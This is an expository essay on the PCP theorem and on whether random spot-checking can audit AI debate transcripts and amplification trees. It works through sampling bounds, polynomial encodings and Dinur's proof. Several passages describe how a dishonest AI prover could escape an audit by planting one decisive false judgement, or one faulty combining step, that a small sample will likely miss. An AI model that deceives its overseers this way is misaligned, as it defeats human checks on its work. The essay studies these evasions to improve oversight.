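# Probabilistically checkable proofs and the random spot-checking of debates and amplification trees

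## What is being spot-checked, and what can a random sample miss?

A probabilistically checkable proof is a mathematical proof written so redundantly that a checker who reads only a few random positions will probably notice if the claim is false. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows that a very large class of proofs can be written this way. People who supervise AI systems have recently become interested in the theorem because these systems now produce records of work far longer than anyone can read. A supervisor could spot-check a record by checking a few random steps instead of all of them. Whether the theorem justifies this depends on what the record contains and how much one wrong step can damage the conclusion.

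The records being spot-checked come from decomposed evaluation, a way of judging a hard question by splitting it into smaller questions, judging those, and combining the answers. Researchers at OpenAI published proposals for its two main forms in 2018.

### Trees and transcripts

Amplification is the earlier of the two ideas. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) let a human expert H call on several copies of an AI agent X. H receives a question, thinks of a helpful subquestion, gives it to a copy of X and reads the answer. After repeating this a few times, H answers the original question. X then trains to predict the answers that H and the copies reach together, so that H has better assistants next time.

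"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) gives the example of a human expert, H, choosing between two designs for a public transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which one costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and construction splits again into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. These questions and their answers, written down, form an amplification tree. Nobody has to take in the whole problem, since H can look at small parts of a hundred-page design document as needed. But each round of the paper's training scheme performs only one level of splitting, and the hierarchy disappears once training ends, so spot-checking a tree requires a version of the procedure that saves it.

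*PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research, grades each attempt against such a tree of requirements. The root requirement might be that "the core contributions of the paper have been reproduced", while those at the bottom cover details such as whether the agent trained a particular model with particular settings. The test's 20 papers have 8,316 bottom-level requirements, or about 416 per paper. Each requirement is weighted by its importance relative to its neighbours.

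The other form is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI agents see the same question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. For example, when the question is where someone should go on holiday, one agent, Alice, says Alaska and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The full reason for the right answer is the tree of every point and counterpoint, which is much too large to show to anyone. A debate follows one path through that tree, and the transcript records that path.

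Debate and amplification are closely related, and Irving and colleagues came across debate while trying to understand amplification better. An amplification tree gives an auditor every branch, including the dull ones, while a debate transcript contains only the branch that the two opponents thought worth disputing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes recursive versions in which the debaters keep narrowing the dispute to sub-problems until the human judges only the last one.

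One branch can still be very long. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof of several thousand pages, in which Alice alleges that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, and another debate of 100 statements, whose judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. They argue that such a judge is still powerful in theory, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end. They worry that real people may make more mistakes when they work with so few statements at a time.

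### Nobody reads the whole thing

Some records are already too long for a person to read in practice. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for reading the records of AI agents, describes one run in which an agent tried to write a publishable machine-learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents. The run came to almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 89% of them from delegated work. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it all would take around 650 hours, or four months of full-time work. This agent was doing research, so its record is not strictly a decomposed evaluation, but delegation makes both kinds of record sprawl in the same way.

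Hiring more readers would help only up to a point. Human time is typically among the most expensive resources in such a scheme (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *Debate is efficient with your time*), and much of the reading calls for specialists, so people read only a sample. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to current practice, assumes that reading every transcript in a large collection is impractical and recommends choosing some for closer review, either at random or strategically. The tool that Pilditch and colleagues built also uses sampling. It can have one language model label the stages of a run and a second model review some of the labels, including some chosen at random as a spot-check.

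### Prover, verifier, oracle

Complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems require, has had terms for this situation since the 1980s. The prover is the strong, untrusted party that makes a claim, and the verifier is the weak party that decides whether to accept it. In AI oversight, the prover is a capable AI model and the verifier is a person, or perhaps a weaker model that people trust. A debate has two provers with opposite claims.

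The classical theory deals with claims about explicit computations, where anyone with the program can work out the correct next step. A question like "Is this study sound?" doesn't come with such a program. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore gives all parties access to an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The oracle stands for human judgement and for outside sources such as search results or sensor readings. During training, a person must make a judgement each time the verifier consults the oracle, so the aim is to keep the number of consultations low.

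A useful checking procedure needs completeness and soundness. Completeness means the verifier accepts a true claim with at least some stated probability when the prover is honest. Soundness means the verifier rejects a false claim with at least some stated probability, whatever a dishonest prover tries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the verifier to accept true claims with probability at least c, which is above 1/2, and false claims with probability at most s, which is below 1/2. The exact values matter little, because the verifier can widen the gap between the two probabilities by repeating the procedure and taking the majority result. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove that in a one-prover protocol, an honest prover always succeeds and a cheating one succeeds at most a third of the time.

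A local check is a judgement of one step based only on that step and the few items it depends on. In an ordinary computation, each step depends on a small, fixed number of earlier entries in the transcript, so a checker can confirm it without reading anything else. A step that consults the oracle may depend on more, since the question to the oracle can be long. In the transit tree, someone doing a local check on the construction estimate would take the figures for comparable projects as given and check only whether the estimate follows from them.

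### A thousand studies, sixty checks

Suppose that an AI system reviews 1,000 studies on the safety of a drug, judges each one sound or flawed, and combines these judgements into one verdict on the evidence. Guan and colleagues use a similar case, in which a language model reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. A human expert can reread any study and tell whether the AI judged it correctly, but has time for only 60. This example assumes for now that the expert never errs, which is optimistic.

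If a fraction ε of the judgements is wrong, a random check lands on a correct one with probability 1 − ε, and k independent checks all land on correct ones with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

With 5% of the judgements wrong and 60 checks, this is 0.95 to the power 60, or about 4.6%. The expert will almost certainly find something. (The formula allows the same study to come up twice. An expert who draws 60 different studies does slightly better and misses about 4.2% of the time.)

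The formula does not include the number of studies. If the AI had reviewed a million studies and got 5% of them wrong, the same 60 checks would be just as likely to catch an error, which is why sampling is attractive. The number of checks needed depends instead on the error rate, ε. For a 95% chance of catching at least one error, the expert needs roughly 3/ε checks.

If the AI gets exactly one judgement wrong, ε is 1/1,000, and sixty random checks miss the error 94% of the time. No way of scheduling the random draws improves on this, so an expert who wants a 95% chance of finding the error has to read 950 of the 1,000 studies.

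This would often be fine. An AI that judges 999 out of 1,000 studies correctly is doing better than most human reviewers would, and if the verdict were something like "most of the evidence is sound", a single error would hardly ever change it. But suppose the rule is "reject if any study is flawed", and the AI calls the one flawed study sound. The verdict then flips from reject to accept because of one error that the audit will probably miss. In proof-system terms, the spot-check has perfect completeness, since a correct record always passes, but almost no soundness, since it accepts this false verdict 94% of the time. Running the audit fifty times and rejecting if any run finds an error lowers the 94% to about 4.5%, but that takes 3,000 checks when the record has only 1,000 entries.

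Some real tasks follow this rule. A mathematical proof with one invalid step is not a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use legal contracts as their motivating case and point to companies and governments that lost millions over a misplaced comma. The extreme case is a computation whose output depends on every oracle answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the verifier would then have to check every answer. They call a computation robust if its output doesn't change when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. A weighted score like the one in *PaperBench* is somewhere in between, since a wrong judgement shifts the total more when the requirement has more weight. Buhl and colleagues similarly distinguish between settings. Their safety argument allows a small fraction of bad outputs from an AI system, but only in settings where a small number of bad decisions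 can do only a small amount of harm.

Under the strict rule, a "reject" verdict is easier for the expert to check than an "accept" verdict. The AI can support a rejection by naming the flawed study, and the expert then has to check only that one. An "accept" verdict is a claim about all 1,000 studies, so no single check can confirm it.

Under random sampling, a prover gains nothing by choosing where to put its mistakes, because no position is safer than any other, but it can still lower its chance of being caught by making fewer of them. A sloppy but honest reviewer with a 5% error rate gets caught. A reviewer that wants the drug approved and understands the rule will make only the one false judgement it needs, which a small sample will probably miss.

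Dubois and colleagues advise reviewers to sample strategically, reading more from rare but important categories. For example, if conversations about mental health crises make up 5% of a collection and are critical to the assessment, reviewers should read them at a higher rate. This works when reviewers can identify the category without checking each item in detail. The expert can reread every study that the AI marked as borderline, but the decisive error is labelled "sound", like the 999 correct judgements around it, and a dishonest prover will not mark it as borderline.

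In a tree, the error can also be in a step that combines judgements. Suppose the AI combines its 1,000 judgements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on up to the verdict. At each of these 999 combining steps, it answers "is there a flawed study anywhere below this point?" All the judgements may be correct, including the one that marks the flawed study as flawed, but at one step above it the AI receives a "yes" and a "no" and answers "no". Every later step then combines its inputs correctly and would pass a local check, because a local check takes the inputs as given. The verdict is false, yet 1,998 of the tree's 1,999 entries would pass. Sixty random checks miss the faulty step 97% of the time.

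The sampling formula is sound, but it depends on ε, the share of wrong steps, which a prover can make as small as the record's format and the decision rule permit. The purpose of the evaluation may fix the rule, since a drug safety standard shouldn't be loosened just to make auditing easier. The format is easier to change. The question is then whether the same verdict can rest on a longer record, whose entries have more ways to contradict one another, so that any false conclusion forces errors in many places.

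## How does a probabilistically checkable proof expose errors from a few positions?

If a computer can check a claim's proof step by step, the prover can rewrite the proof in a format where any attempted proof of a false conclusion fails at least a fixed fraction of the verifier's possible checks. Complexity theorists call this property a gap. The PCP theorem guarantees that such a rewriting exists and that it isn't unmanageably long.

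### The statement

The theorem concerns NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n. A standard example is whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Nobody knows a fast way to decide this for large networks, but anyone who has such a colouring can check it one link at a time. Formal mathematics is another example, since a computer can confirm that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines.

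An ordinary verifier for such a problem reads the whole proof. Dinur (2007), in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, defines a class PCP[r, q] for verifiers that read less. A problem belongs to this class if it has a verifier that uses O(r) random bits and reads O(q) bits of the proof, where O(·) allows for a constant factor, and that meets two requirements:

- If the claim is true, some proof makes the verifier accept with probability 1.
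- If the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/2, whatever proof the prover supplies.

In this notation the PCP theorem is

$$\mathrm{NP} = \mathrm{PCP}[\log n,\,1].$$

The 1 means that the verifier reads a constant number of bits, whether the original proof fills one page or a million. Ten independent runs reduce the 1/2 to 1/1,024.

The limit on randomness keeps the proof to polynomial length. A verifier that tosses c log n coins has only n^c possible runs, and each run reads a constant number of positions. All the runs together therefore read at most a constant multiple of n^c positions, and the rest of the proof can be dropped. Without this limit, the theorem would allow proofs of exponential length, which are too long to write down in practice.

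The verifier reads only a few positions in the proof, but it still reads the whole input, which matters for auditing. Arora and Safra (1998), in *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs*, point out that reading the input already takes time proportional to its length. In the drug review from the previous section, the input would include the text of all 1,000 studies and the rule for judging them.

### From exponential proofs to three bits

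Probabilistically checkable proofs grew out of interactive proofs, which researchers introduced in the 1980s partly for use in cryptography. In one version, a verifier questions several provers who can't communicate with one another. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser showed in 1988 that these provers are equivalent to one long string that is written in advance and that the verifier can read at any position. Babai, Fortnow and Lund then proved that a polynomial-time verifier could check exponentially long proofs in this way.

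Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) then scaled the result down to proofs of ordinary size in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*. They showed how to turn any formal proof into a "transparent" one, which a verifier can check in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. They had in mind proofs that no single person could check, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which ran to an estimated 15,000 pages. They also wanted to check the work of untrustworthy computers, which is close to what people now want from AI oversight. In their setup, "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers" whose software may be powerful but unreliable.

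Babai and colleagues required the theorem itself to be encoded with an error-correcting code so that the verifier would not have to read the input in full. Otherwise the prover could supply a valid proof of a slightly different theorem, and a verifier who sampled only a few positions would not notice the change.

Feige and colleagues soon reduced both the number of random bits and the number of proof bits read to about log n · log log n. They also discovered that such results can be used to prove that certain optimisation problems are hard even to approximate, which has been the theorem's main application in complexity theory ever since. In work first presented in 1992, Arora and Safra reduced the number of random bits to log n and the number of proof bits read to slightly more than the square root of log n. Soon afterwards, Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy completed the theorem by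 reducing the number of proof bits read to a constant.

Håstad's *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) gives a verifier that reads three bits and decides solely on their exclusive-or, which is whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. For any fixed ε above zero, it accepts a correct proof of a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2 + ε. The small chance of rejecting a correct proof comes from using such a simple test. Each check is a linear equation, and a computer can quickly solve a system of linear equations if all of them can hold at once. If correct proofs always passed, a computer could therefore quickly solve every problem in NP.

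The expert in the drug review had time for 60 checks, and reading 60 bits is enough for twenty runs of Håstad's verifier. With ε = 0.001, a false claim passes all twenty runs about one time in a million, while a true claim with a correct proof fails at least one run at most 2% of the time. With 60 checks of the ordinary record, the expert missed a single decisive error 94% of the time, and the difference comes entirely from what the prover had to write down.

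### Encoding a thousand judgements

Each study the AI judged sound gets a 1, and each one it judged flawed gets a 0. The prover now does arithmetic modulo the prime number 100,003, so results wrap around when they reach 100,003, as hours do on a clock. Under this arithmetic, the whole numbers from 0 to 100,002 form a field, which means that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide them (except by zero) and the usual rules of algebra hold.

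Exactly one polynomial P of degree at most 999 equals the first judgement at 1, the second at 2, and so on up to the last at 1,000. The prover writes out the value of P at all 100,003 points. Positions 1 to 1,000 hold the original list, which determines the other 99,003 entries.

It is easier to see what this does with three judgements and arithmetic modulo 11. If all three studies are sound, the polynomial is the constant 1, and the encoding is a row of eleven 1s. If the third study is flawed, the polynomial is

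$$P(x) = 1 - \frac{(x-1)(x-2)}{2},$$

and its values at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, followed by its value at 0, are 1, 1, 0, 9, 6, 2, 8, 2, 6, 9, 0. The two lists differ in one place out of three, but their encodings differ in nine places out of eleven.

This happens because a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere has at most d zeros. Two different lists of 1,000 judgements give two different polynomials, P and P′, whose difference has degree at most 999. The encodings can therefore agree at no more than 999 points, and for a random point r,

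$$\Pr[P(r) = P'(r)] \le \frac{999}{100{,}003} < 1\%.$$

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this bound to polynomials in several variables. If such a polynomial has total degree d and isn't zero everywhere, it is zero at most at a fraction d/|F| of the points, where |F| is the number of elements in the field.

If the expert had a trusted encoding of the correct judgements, comparing it with the AI's encoding at one random position would expose a single wrong judgement more than 99% of the time. But an expert who had that encoding wouldn't need an audit. The encoding makes any difference between two lists easy to see but doesn't show which list is right, so the verifier also needs a rule to test the AI's list against.

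The verifier samples at random from this encoded string, never from the ordinary record. The entry at position 40,000, for example, is a number of up to six digits that can change when any one of the 1,000 judgements changes, which is why reading a single entry can reveal so much. Positions 1 to 1,000 hold the original judgements, so an expert who samples only from those gains nothing from the encoding.

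### What if the string isn't an encoding?

The description so far assumes that the prover writes down the values of a polynomial. A dishonest prover can write anything, including a string that matches the encoding of one list in some positions and the encoding of another list elsewhere. The verifier therefore has to test whether the string is close to some valid encoding. Closeness is enough because any two valid encodings differ in over 99% of their positions, so a string that differs from one of them in 10% of its positions differs from every other in more than 89%.

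Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised the simplest test of this kind, which works on a different encoding called the Hadamard code. Suppose there are three judgements, 1, 0 and 1. The code has one entry for every way of selecting some of them, and each entry is the sum of the selected judgements modulo 2. Position 110 selects the first and second judgements, so it holds 1 + 0 = 1. Position 101 selects the first and third and holds 1 + 1 = 0.

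| Position | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To test a string f, the verifier picks two random positions x and y, adds them digit by digit modulo 2 to get a third position, and checks whether

$$f(x) + f(y) = f(x+y) \pmod 2.$$

A valid encoding always passes, because any judgement that both x and y select counts twice when their entries are added, and so contributes zero modulo 2. For example, x = 110 and y = 011 give the third position 101. The entries at x and y are both 1, so they add up to 0 modulo 2, which matches the entry at 101.

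Suppose the prover changes the last entry, at 111, from 0 to 1. If the verifier picks 110 and 001, the two entries add to 0, but the entry at 111 is now 1, so the test fails. The change is exposed by 18 of the 64 possible pairs (28%), those for which the verifier reads the altered entry exactly once in its three readings.

A table with eight entries is short enough to read in full, but the general result holds for a table of any length. If a string differs from every valid encoding in at least a fraction δ of its positions, the test rejects it with probability at least δ. Arora and Barak prove this in their standard textbook, *Computational Complexity*, using Fourier analysis, which here means measuring how closely the string matches each valid encoding.

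A string that passes may still contain a few wrong entries, and a dishonest prover would put them where they did the most damage. To learn the first judgement, the verifier therefore picks a random x and adds the entries at x and x + 100, instead of reading position 100 directly. Everything in the sum cancels except the first judgement. Each of the two positions is random on its own, so if a fraction δ of the entries is wrong, the result is wrong with probability at most 2δ. In the altered table, this method gives the right answer for six of the eight choices of x. Babai and colleagues use a comparable method to repair a slightly damaged proof one digit at a time.

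The drawback of the Hadamard code is its length. Encoding 1,000 judgements would take 2 to the power 1,000 entries, far more than there are particles in the visible universe. The polynomial encoding needs only 100,003 entries, but it is harder to test in the form given above. Any 1,000 values fit some polynomial of degree 999 or less, so a verifier would have to read at least 1,001 entries to find a contradiction, which is more than the 1,000 judgements in the original list.

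Published constructions avoid this by using polynomials in several variables. For example, the prover could arrange the 1,000 judgements in a 10 × 10 × 10 cube and encode them with a polynomial of degree at most 9 in each of three variables. Along any straight line, this becomes a polynomial in one variable of degree at most 27. Twenty-eight values on the line determine all the others, so a twenty-ninth can be checked against them. Babai, Fortnow and Lund used polynomials of degree at most 1 in each variable. Along any line parallel to an axis, three values are then enough for a check, because any two determine the third.

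### Turning the rule into algebra

Once the string has passed these tests, the verifier knows that it is close to the encoding of some list, but the list may still break the rule. As in the tree from the previous section, the AI may judge every study correctly and then go wrong while combining the judgements. Take a simpler record, in which the AI works through the studies in order and keeps a running verdict V. The running verdict should be 1 for as long as every study has been sound, and it should drop to 0 for good at the first flawed one. Multiplication expresses this neatly:

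$$V(i) = V(i-1)\,P(i) \quad \text{for } i = 2, \dots, 1000.$$

Suppose the AI correctly marks study 412 as flawed and lets V drop to 0, but then writes a 1 at step 700 and continues from there. The final verdict is "accept". Every other step follows correctly from the one before it.

The prover encodes the running verdicts in the same way as the judgements, as a polynomial V of degree at most 999. Consider the polynomial

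$$D(x) = V(x) - V(x-1)\,P(x),$$

which has degree at most 1,998. The AI followed the rule at every step exactly when D is zero at 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. By ordinary algebra, that is the case exactly when D is a multiple of

$$Z(x) = (x-2)(x-3)\cdots(x-1000).$$

The prover therefore also writes out a table for the quotient, a polynomial Q of degree at most 999 with D = ZQ. The verifier picks one random point r, calculates Z(r) for itself, reads four numbers from the proof, and checks whether

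$$V(r) - V(r-1)\,P(r) = Z(r)\,Q(r).$$

The false entry at step 700 makes D(700) different from zero, so D is not a multiple of Z, and no table for Q can make the two sides the same polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1,998 agree on at most 1,998 of the 100,003 points, or just under 2%. One random check therefore catches the single bad step at least 98% of the time. This assumes the tables are exact encodings. If they are only close to exact encodings, the verifier has to allow for the chance of reading a wrong entry. Similar equations tie the first running verdict to the first judgement and the last running verdict to the verdict the prover claims.

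The example uses one very simple rule, but the method extends to any computation. Babai and colleagues first write down the computation's history so that any error produces a conflict between two records. They then turn the history into a colouring of a fixed network, where the only check is whether each pair of neighbours has a permitted combination of colours. Finally, they translate those conditions into polynomials, using 1 for true and 0 for false, so "A and B" becomes AB and "not A" becomes 1 − A.

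This verifier still reads more than a constant number of bits. Each number modulo 100,003 takes 17 bits, and longer records need bigger fields. Arora and Safra got around this by composing two verifiers. Instead of reading the few large numbers in full, the outer verifier passes the check to an inner verifier, which checks an additional short proof that the numbers would have passed. The prover has to supply one of these short proofs for every random choice the outer verifier could make. But each proof concerns only a tiny piece of the record, so the prover can use a very wasteful encoding for it, such as the Hadamard code.

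The check caught the AI's error at step 700 because that step contradicted the AI's own judgements. If the AI had instead wrongly marked study 412 as sound, all the entries of P and all the running verdicts would be 1, every equation would hold at every point, and the verifier would accept with probability 1. For the check to catch this error too, the prover would have to encode the whole computation that leads from the text of study 412 to the word "flawed", and somebody would first have to define "flawed" precisely enough for a computer to apply.

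### Growing the gap instead

The algebraic proof produces a large gap in one step. Dinur proved the same theorem by starting with a tiny gap and doubling it repeatedly. Her proof uses much less algebra and is closer to how people think about auditing, because it begins with a list of local checks, and perhaps only one of them fails.

Dinur represents the record as a constraint graph. Each vertex stands for an entry, and each edge stands for a check on the two entries it joins. In the colouring problem, the entries are colours, and every edge requires its two ends to have different colours. The unsat-value of the graph is the smallest fraction of edges that fail, over all ways of filling in the entries. If a verifier checks one edge at random, a dishonest prover can lower the probability of rejection to the unsat-value but no further. Proving the PCP theorem therefore amounts to finding a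 transformation that keeps satisfiable graphs satisfiable and gives all other graphs an unsat-value above some positive constant.

At the start, all that anyone can say about an uncolourable graph with m edges is that at least one edge must fail, so the unsat-value is at least 1/m. This is the auditor's worst case. Dinur shows how to turn any constraint graph G into a new graph G′ with

$$\mathrm{UNSAT}(G') \ge \min\bigl(2\cdot\mathrm{UNSAT}(G),\ \alpha\bigr),$$

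where α is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the size of the graph. If it was possible to satisfy every check in G, it is still possible in G′, and G′ is larger than G by at most a constant factor C. A graph with 1,000 edges needs at most ten rounds of this, because ten doublings multiply a fraction by 1,024. The graph grows by a factor of at most C to the power 10. In general, log m rounds increase the size to some fixed power of m, which the theorem allows.

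Bundling the checks increases the fraction that fail. If each new check consists of t old ones and fails when any of them fails, a small fraction of failures grows by a factor of about t. Using every possible bundle of t checks from m would give m^t new checks, and after a few rounds the list would be impossibly long. Dinur bundles only checks that lie along a walk through the graph. As *The Quantum PCP Conjecture* (2013) explains, if each vertex has D edges, this gives at most m·D^t bundles. With 1,000 checks, ten edges per vertex and t = 5, that is 100 million bundles instead of a million billion.

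Walks can replace independent draws only if the graph is an expander. In an expander, each vertex has a small, fixed number of edges, but the number of edges leaving any group of up to half the vertices is at least a fixed multiple of the group's size. A random walk therefore can't stay in one region for long, and after a few steps its position is close to random. In other graphs, the failing edges might all lie in a region that most walks never enter. So Dinur begins each round by replacing each vertex with a cluster of copies, one for each of its edges, and linking the copies with checks that they are equal. These links also form an expander, so a prover who gives different values to different copies fails many equality checks. She then adds edges whose checks always pass to make the whole graph an expander. This reduces the fraction of checks that fail, but only by a constant factor.

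In the main step, called powering, each vertex gets a much longer entry that lists a claimed value for every vertex within about t/2 steps. Each new check compares the entries at the two ends of a t-step walk, and passes only if their claims are compatible and satisfy the old checks between them. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (2024) describes the neighbourhoods in Dinur's proof as the basis for a natural test that needs only two readings.

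A dishonest prover can exploit the overlaps by giving a vertex different colours in different long entries. To handle this, Dinur assigns each vertex the colour that the long entries about t/2 steps away give it most often. These colours form an ordinary assignment for the old graph, so at least a fraction UNSAT(G) of the old edges must fail under it. If a walk crosses one of these edges near its middle, there is a constant chance that the entries at both ends of the walk give the winning colours, in which case the new check fails. Dinur counts only about √t steps around the middle of each walk, so she shows that the fraction of failures grows by a factor of about √t. A variant by Radhakrishnan achieves a factor of t.

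Powering makes the entries very long. With three colours, four edges per vertex and t = 4, a single entry can take 3 to the power 16, or about 43 million, different values, and another round would make this number much larger. Each round therefore ends with alphabet reduction, which uses Arora and Safra's idea of composing verifiers to replace each check on two long entries with a small system of checks on short ones. The prover writes each long entry in an error-correcting code, and all the checks that involve that entry use the same encoded copy. If each check had its own copy, the prover could satisfy them all separately with entries that don't match. The code can be very inefficient. The long code, for example, turns a message of 5 bits into more than 4 billion bits, but this is still a constant because the length of the entries depends on t and not on the size of the record.

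In the version by Arora and Barak, powering multiplies the fraction of failures by six and alphabet reduction divides it by three, which leaves the doubling. Their construction is impractical to carry out literally, because for entries with two possible values and ten edges per vertex, their bound guarantees a sixfold gain only when t is close to 10 to the power 16, and the length of the entries is exponential in t. Their proof aims to be easy to follow, and much more efficient constructions exist. Dinur herself obtains proofs whose length is n times a power of log n. Still, "a constant number of bits" describes how the amount of checking grows with the length of the record, and an auditor can learn very little from it about how much work one particular record would take.

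### What the prover and verifier must agree to

Both proofs of the theorem need a formally specified rule. The verifier in the drug example could check the running verdicts because the rule was multiplication, which is still defined at a random point like 40,000, where there is no study. Babai and colleagues note that even a mathematical theorem would first have to incorporate its definitions, axioms and rules of inference, which would make it "very large and ugly", though still easy for a computer to handle. The question "Is this study sound?" has no such formula. If only a person can answer it, the verifier is consulting an oracle. The theorem doesn't relativise, meaning it can fail once the computation depends on an oracle's answers.

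The prover must also finish writing the proof before the verifier asks for any entries, because the probabilities above assume a fixed string and a random choice of positions. Arora and Safra define a verifier that uses only the input and its coin tosses to choose all the positions it will read, and the string doesn't change while the verifier reads it. A prover who knew the positions in advance could make just those entries consistent with one another. A program that calculates entries on request could do the same, since, as Babai and colleagues warn, it could adapt each answer to the verifier's earlier questions.

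The prover also does the encoding. The verifier can't, because encoding 1,000 judgements requires reading all of them, which would remove the benefit of sampling. In the drug example, the prover has to supply the tables for P, V and Q as well as the record itself. Debate transcripts and amplification trees are written in ordinary sentences, and sampling them more carefully does not encode them.

Finally, the local checks, in which the verifier adds and multiplies a handful of numbers, must always give the right result. The gap guarantees that a false claim violates many checks, but this helps only if the verifier detects the violations. If it consistently missed one type, a dishonest prover could arrange the record so that every violation was of that type, and reading more positions would not help.

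## Why does the theorem fail when the checks are human judgements?

Suppose the AI in the drug review wrongly calls study 412 sound and then reasons correctly from there. The encoding catches this error only if a formula ties each judgement of "sound" to the text of the study. If "sound" means whatever a human expert would say after reading the study, the encoding has no such formula to use. Under the strict rule, which rejects the drug if any study is flawed, a single prover can offer no substitute for this algebraic check.

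### Seven parts randomised, three parts blinded

Suppose only two facts about a study matter. Let a be 1 if the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and 0 if they didn't. Let b be 1 if the study was blind, meaning that the patients didn't know which treatment they were getting, and 0 otherwise. If a study is sound exactly when a and b are both 1, the standard is the product ab.

The prover can encode the first fact for all 1,000 studies as a polynomial A and the second as a polynomial B. The judgements are then correct exactly when P(x) − A(x)B(x) is zero at every whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the verifier can test this at one random point, just as it tested the running verdicts. At position 40,000, A might be 7 and B might be 3. These values have no meaning as answers to whether a study was randomised or blinded, but the verifier can still multiply them to get 21 and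 complete the check.

Now let an expert decide instead, and write H(a, b) for the expert's answer, with 1 for sound and 0 for flawed. The verifier can learn H only by asking, and only for the four combinations that a real study can have. A polynomial that agrees with the expert on all four does exist:

$$H(0,0)(1-a)(1-b) + H(0,1)(1-a)b + H(1,0)\,a(1-b) + H(1,1)\,ab.$$

At a = 7 and b = 3, its value is

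$$12\,H(0,0) - 18\,H(0,1) - 14\,H(1,0) + 21\,H(1,1).$$

This comes to 21 for an expert who insists on both facts and 7 for one who forgives a lack of blinding. Each of the four answers affects the value, so the verifier needs all four to compute it.

This is easy with two facts, but 300 yes-or-no facts have 2^300 combinations, and the review covers at most 1,000 of them. If the verifier asked the expert directly about a study that is seven parts randomised and three parts blinded, the expert would not know how to answer, and any numbers the expert made up would almost certainly not fit the polynomial. The prover could supply a value, but the verifier would have no easy way to check it.

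Dinur's proof has the same difficulty at the start, because each check in her constraint graph must compare two short entries. The question "Would the expert call this forty-page study sound?" is a single check on a very long entry, and nobody can break it into short checks without knowing how the expert reaches the answer.

### Theorems that survive an oracle

A theorem relativises if it still holds when every party may query the same oracle. Many theorems about computation relativise. One example, given in the lecture notes *Relativizations. Baker-Gill-Solovay Theorem* (Lee, Liu and Okpara, 2003), is the space hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers with substantially more memory can solve problems that computers with less memory can't. The usual proof has one machine simulate another step by step. When a step is an oracle query, the simulating machine makes the same query and continues.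 The proof of the PCP theorem can't treat a step as a black box like this, because it has to rewrite the step as a polynomial.

Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. People can ask a human judge questions, but they can't read off a circuit that computes the judge's answers, so they can't use an oversight method that needs one.

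The test is a heuristic. Nobody has defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result, and the answer can depend on technicalities. Fortnow points out in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994) that oracles are given to particular machines, never to a class of problems, and that a theorem may appear to fail just because the machines query the oracle in a clumsy way. Somebody may also find a useful oversight method that violates the heuristic, which would be welcome because non-relativising techniques are often more powerful.

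Passing the test isn't enough either. A single oracle shared by prover and verifier is a fair model of the limits of human judgement, but it leaves out any hunches of its own that an AI system may have and can't explain or break into steps.

The heuristic is also meant for messy evaluations that people check. The older techniques are still available when a program can do the checking. Chen and colleagues mention self-proving models, proposed by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, which learn to answer a question and then prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. These models work on computations that already have interactive proofs.

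### How the proof systems fail

The problem first became clear in interactive proofs with a single prover, in which a verifier with limited time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The class of problems with such proofs is called IP. In 1986 Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some claims of the form "this network has no valid three-colouring" have no interactive proof. They conjectured that this was also true without an oracle.

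They were wrong. In 1989 Fortnow, Lund, Karloff and Nisan proved that all claims of this type do have interactive proofs. Shamir then proved that IP = PSPACE, where PSPACE is the much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Both proofs turn logical formulas into polynomials over a finite field, as the proof of the PCP theorem does. The earlier oracle result still stands, so neither proof relativises.

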